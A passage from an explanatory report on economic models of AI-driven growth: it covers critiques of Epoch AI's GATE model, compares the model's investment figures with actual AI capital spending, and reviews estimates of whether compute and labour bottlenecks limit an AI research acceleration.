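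Potlogea and Ho concluded from such results that bottlenecks between tasks hold back growth less than they had expected. But the table above shows that growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. At 30% automation, output can rise to at most 1.8 times its old level before firms add capital. That is growth of about 22% a year if the rise takes three years, but only about 6% if it takes ten. The early surge therefore depends largely on the planner's decision to automate as fast as possible.

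Epoch AI says GATE's results are not its forecasts and recommends using the model to study general patterns. At launch, it called the immediate jump in spending unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The documentation warns that the program can fail to find the best path for some settings.

### The objections and who raised them

Few people have published detailed critiques of GATE. Epoch AI posted reviews by the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. The technical paper lists most of their objections among its limitations.

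| Objection | On the modellers' own list? | Outside critics | Setting that partly addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner foresees everything and acts for everyone | Yes | Golub | Doubt about how far automation can go; lower returns to research |
| The curve from compute to tasks is too simple | Yes | Benzell and Fradkin | Users can move its start and end |
| One fixed number governs how all tasks combine | Yes | Golub; Benzell and Fradkin | Users can change the number |
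| Regulation and adoption take time | Partly | Benzell and Fradkin | Workers who never change tasks |
| Robots, energy and data may be scarce | Yes | Benzell and Fradkin, on physical work | Costs of rapid chip production and a limit on heat |
| The model has no wages, prices or interest rates | Yes | None | None |
| AI may become far better than people at research | Partly | Greenblatt | None that he found |
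| AI development may do harm | No | Golub | None |

Benzell and Fradkin thought the step from compute to automation was the essential question and that the modellers had hardly justified their answer. They described the curve as S-shaped, though it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, flat at both ends. Their criticism still applies, because no data show that each tenfold increase in compute automates the same share of tasks. Benzell joked that the initial 10% came from nowhere. The modellers chose it to match the share of world output spent on running compute, but it doesn't measure how many tasks AI can do.

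The two economists also objected that GATE uses the same number for how well any task can replace any other, even for pairs like trimming hedges and driving a bus. Fradkin added that automating a task may bring little gain if people would otherwise have skipped it. His example was the podcast's transcript, which probably wouldn't exist if software couldn't write it. Golub worried that the way people and AI work together will change as AI improves. An AI that now helps an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. He thought this could change the model's main results.

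Foresight is easier to test because users can make the planner uncertain. For example, they can have it assume a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The planner then invests less until AI passes that level. But in every simulation, automation eventually reaches the highest level the planner considered possible. The setting therefore shows the delay that doubt causes when the optimists are right, but not what happens if investors spend trillions and automation stops at 30%. Users can set a lower ceiling for automation, but then the planner knows about it from the start.

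Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They pointed out that such growth needs large gains throughout the economy, including from people who mine by hand or clean houses, and that housing, politics and clinical trials would be slow to change. GATE's closest equivalent to such delays is a setting in which displaced workers never move. When this setting is combined with doubtful investors and lower returns to research, GATE still projects growth of 12% a year at 40% automation. But the combination leaves out laws that reserve work for people and any shortage of robots.

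GATE caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because the heat from more would become a problem for the planet. This cap is ten orders of magnitude above the starting value, so it hardly affects the early years. The modellers' own paper cites a tighter limit from a study by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, which found that moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even if algorithms improve by the full 10,000-fold, GATE's default requirement implies a physical run of 10^30 FLOP, which is within that range. GATE leaves this limit out, which could make full automation arrive too early in the model.

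GATE is harder to check because it leaves out wages and prices. Interest rates and share prices partly reflect what investors expect, so a version that calculated them could be tested against real markets before automation happens. The modellers give this as one reason to build such a version. GATE also cannot show who gains, because it models an average household and leaves out who owns the AI and what displaced workers live on.

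Greenblatt thought GATE was too conservative. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he called some of its assumptions about AI research fatal because they in effect left out superhuman AI. In GATE, algorithmic progress depends on dollars spent, and the model doesn't separately represent AI researchers becoming faster and more capable. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the world economy grew by roughly 1,000%. The model also holds productivity outside AI constant, so AI never speeds up other science.

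Potlogea and Ho were somewhat reassured that critics attacked GATE from both sides. But the two sides mostly objected to different parts of the forecast, so correcting one error wouldn't correct the other. The economists objected to a surge in the first two years, which comes from the planner's foresight, while Greenblatt objected to how little AI speeds up its own development later.

### Why companies spend so much less

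Using Financial Times figures, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The table compares these amounts with GATE's results, using the model's figure of $110 trillion for world output.

| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's estimate of actual compute investment at the start of 2025 | $200 billion | 0.2% |
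| Four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 0.4% |
| Four companies, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.7% |
| GATE for 2025, with investor doubt and lower returns to research | about $16 trillion | about 15% |
| GATE for 2025, default | about $25 trillion | about 24% |

The comparison is rough because the four companies also spend on things other than AI, and many others invest in AI too. But adjusting for this could not close the gap, which is about 60-fold in 2025 and 34-fold between the planned spending for 2026 and GATE's figure for 2025.

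One reading is that companies invest too little. A company that discovers a better algorithm loses some of the benefit to rivals who copy it, so it has less reason to look for one than the planner has. Potlogea and Ho tested this by setting GATE's allowance for such spillovers to 10, and the initial investment barely changed. However, this allowance applies only to research. The planner still counts everything households gain from buying chips and running AI on them, whereas a company counts only its profit. The test therefore doesn't rule out the problem Davidson had conceded, that AI companies may capture too little of the value they create.

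The other reading is that investors doubt the returns GATE assumes. Adding investor doubt to the research allowance cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, so doubt matters more than research spillovers. But in the model, investors who saw an even chance of full automation would still spend far more than real investors do. Real investors may think the chance is much smaller, or expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. Potlogea and Ho mention all these explanations and don't know which matters most, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little.

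In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Wachter and Wachter instead use observed investment to infer how much growth investors expect from AI. On this approach, low spending suggests modest expectations, whereas in GATE it suggests underinvestment. Neither method alone can show which interpretation is right, because Wachter and Wachter rely on investors' judgement and GATE relies on its modellers' assumptions about automation. The comparison is strong evidence against GATE as a description of how companies behave, but weaker evidence about what AI could do, since investors may expect automation and still doubt that they will profit from it.

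Golub questioned whether more investment would be desirable. Companies ignore both the benefits their research brings to others and the harm it may cause, which Golub said could include dangerous weapons and political instability. If the harms are large enough, the best level of spending could be below the current one. GATE's planner counts only consumption, so the $25 trillion figure does not account for them.

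Spending has moved towards GATE's figure. If the four companies kept raising it by 77% a year, they would spend about $4 trillion in 2029 and reach $25 trillion in about 2032. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" for the whole industry. But rising investment fits both readings, because investors could be correcting an old mistake or responding to revenue that they had no reason to expect in 2025.

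### What Epoch AI changed

Potlogea and Ho say that Epoch AI added the settings for doubt, research spillovers and immobile workers while developing GATE, because the basic results were too aggressive. The settings were therefore not a response to criticism after the launch. The modellers left them off by default to see what the basic model implied without pushing it towards a result they preferred. Benzell also commented on an early version, and said on the podcast that the modellers had only partly dealt with his points.

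In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho published the fuller analysis of the results that the launch post had promised, and their conclusions moved away from the economists' position. They expected rapid growth under a wider range of conditions than before, and thought much larger investments could be justified. They recommended only moderate confidence, and rejected both the view that growth above 30% a year is almost impossible this century and the view that it is almost certain. They also wrote that the case for more investment has to be weighed against the harms of AI development, the point Golub had found missing from the paper.

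The modellers left a market version of GATE, data requirements and the effect of AI on other research for future work. According to the documentation, Epoch AI still plans to release a full sensitivity analysis. The documentation currently lists the most important inputs as the compute needed for full automation, the gap between early and full automation, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. The modellers drew on Cotra or Davidson for all of these, so much of the criticism of those two older models also applies to GATE.

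## Estimating whether bottlenecks slow an AI-driven acceleration

Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both forecast rapid change because, in both, AI supplies a vast amount of new labour. Sceptics reply that extra labour helps little when something else is scarce. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million more of them might spend most of their time waiting for results. Human labour could also limit progress if AI remains unable to do some research tasks.

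### A ceiling that depends on one parameter

Economists often describe such shortages with this production function:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the speed at which algorithms improve, L is human or AI research labour, and K is the compute available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labour relative to compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily the two replace each other, from 1 for perfect substitutes down to minus infinity for inputs that are useless without each other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

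If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as AI labour grows without limit, so Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, progress can become up to twice as fast as today if ρ is −1, and up to 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. The table also gives the speed for finite increases in labour.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
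| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates imply a ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

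The weight a matters as much as ρ, though the debate has paid it less attention. If companies choose their inputs sensibly, a equals labour's share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, from the share of labour in American research budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 for a weight of 0.7 and about 8 for a weight of one third. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself sets ρ to 0, so its model has no ceiling.)

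### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies minimise costs, so if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company should use 10^σ times as much compute per researcher.

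Their basic version gave σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour could easily replace compute, and there would be no ceiling. In their other version, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. This gave σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

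An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce either a high or a low estimate of σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and companies respond by using 380 times as much compute per researcher. This very strong response implies a σ of 2.58. But suppose the largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold over the same period. An experiment of that size now costs 100 times as much, and each researcher can run 0.38 times as many. That is a small reduction for a 100-fold price rise, so σ is only about 0.2.

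Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The basic version has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the basic version described research correctly.

The data are weak in either case. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so their estimate for that version depends on how staff numbers moved with prices. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio was constant, but changes in it over the decade could distort both results.

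The estimates also depend on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, the basic version gave σ = 0.89. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, while the basic version's main estimate is above 1. Taken at face value, 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a high one of about 300 with equal weights.

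In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, progress in AI could explode on fixed hardware, provided the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, this can happen only if better algorithms make further improvements so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

### The case for strong bottlenecks

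In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI admitted that there was no good estimate of ρ for AI research. It argued that other industries should guide expectations, and cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about five. Epoch AI wrote that an acceleration based on software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but Davidson couldn't tell how it had reached that figure.

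The way AI research works is a stronger argument for bottlenecks than the analogy with factories. Researchers can rarely tell in advance which idea will succeed, and ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments. Growth economists have found the same pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. Once AIs have made the experiments as efficient as they can, progress on fixed hardware would slow.

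The experiments may also have to be large. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality A and T. If A and T both start at 10, improving the algorithms a hundredfold does not raise capability unless training compute also increases.

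However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

A shortage of people could also be a bottleneck. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an Epoch AI essay, argues that full automation of research is harder than it looks because most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities such as acting independently and keeping track of a long project. But this bottleneck can shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks in which each task limits the others, and the share that only humans can do falls as technology advances. Under the formula in Davidson's takeoff model, equivalent to a ρ of −0.5 between tasks, automating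 90% of research tasks can multiply research labour by at most 1,000, and automating 99% by at most a million. The paper leaves out experimental compute, which could still be scarce even when no task needs a person.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson considers the factory estimates a weak guide. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an AI-driven acceleration would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI workers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that replacing every employee with one as good as the company's best would speed up progress sixfold.

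He also points out that estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested that firms take time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AIs that think quickly might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

His most important reply is that compute matters only because it runs experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow, so the ceiling rises. Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ below 1 omits this effect because it holds compute fixed.

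Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ of zero for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen on fixed hardware, because total compute grew rapidly throughout the decade and may have produced much of the algorithmic progress.

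The production function creates a problem for the sceptics too, because it treats both inputs alike. If ρ is −0.4, a company with a fixed staff can't speed up more than about sixfold, however much compute it buys. Yet training compute has grown much faster than staff and companies still want more compute, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bottleneck on raw compute. The objection doesn't apply if the bottleneck is near-frontier experiments, because those never became plentiful.

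Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this mainly on how fast progress could become with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Because they could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the system, he finds a ceiling below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. His range is therefore a judgement about maximum speed, converted into values of ρ by assuming equal weights. If labour's weight is instead one third, a 30-fold ceiling requires a ρ of about −0.12.

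Davidson also says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar forecasts in the early stages, when AI has multiplied research labour by 10 to 1,000. That is right at 10 times the labour, but at 1,000 times, progress is 10 times as fast with a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times as fast with a ρ of 0. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

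### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a production function. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no further growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

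The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. Capability is measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

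Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for AI progress to keep speeding up by itself, but seem to be getting stronger.

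This conclusion depends on their figure for algorithmic progress. They cite other estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The table shows the results of repeating their calculation with each figure, under the same assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Product if AI doubled productivity | Product if it quadrupled it |
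|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most extreme combination exceeds 1, and Cunningham and colleagues think its fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower every product. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion is therefore reasonable, but the effect could be much stronger in the latest few of the 16 points than the average suggests.

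A product above 1 would not guarantee a long acceleration either, because bottlenecks weaken the loop as AI labour grows. In the production function with equal weights, 1% more labour initially makes progress 0.5% faster. After labour has grown a thousandfold, another 1% makes progress only 0.2% faster if ρ is −0.2, and 0.06% faster if ρ is −0.4. Some improvements also have natural limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

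One experiment suggests that returns to AI labour can fall quickly. METR had six AI models speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a further 1% speed-up cost roughly $2,500 in human labour, and each AI could spend up to $10,000 on computing. The AIs found some gains cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The result is evidence about the AIs' research ability more than about scarce compute, and it comes from a single, already heavily optimised task.

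Whitfill and Cunningham, who wrote the paper with seven other economists, call its calibration "very loose". In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Data that would narrow the dispute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A company could randomly give some research teams more labour and others more compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

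The managers' answers would help measure the weight a but would tell us little about ρ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33% if ρ is −1, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 41% if it is 0, and no manager can estimate precisely enough to tell these apart. A hundredfold increase would make progress 2, 6 or 10 times as fast, respectively. Nobody can hire that many people for a test, but a company could give one team 100 times as many AI agents as another and give both the same experimental compute.

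Companies could also publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. No public data exist on spending on agents, so outsiders can't calculate how fast research effort is growing. With figures for training compute since 2024, they could also tell whether algorithms are improving threefold or tenfold a year.

Researchers could help resolve the disagreement over near-frontier experiments by taking improvements that AIs found in small training runs and testing them in runs 1,000 times as large. If most still helped at that scale, a company with fixed hardware could learn a great deal from small experiments, and Davidson's low estimate of the bottleneck would be much more plausible. If most did not, more AI researchers would mainly produce more ideas that only a large run could test.
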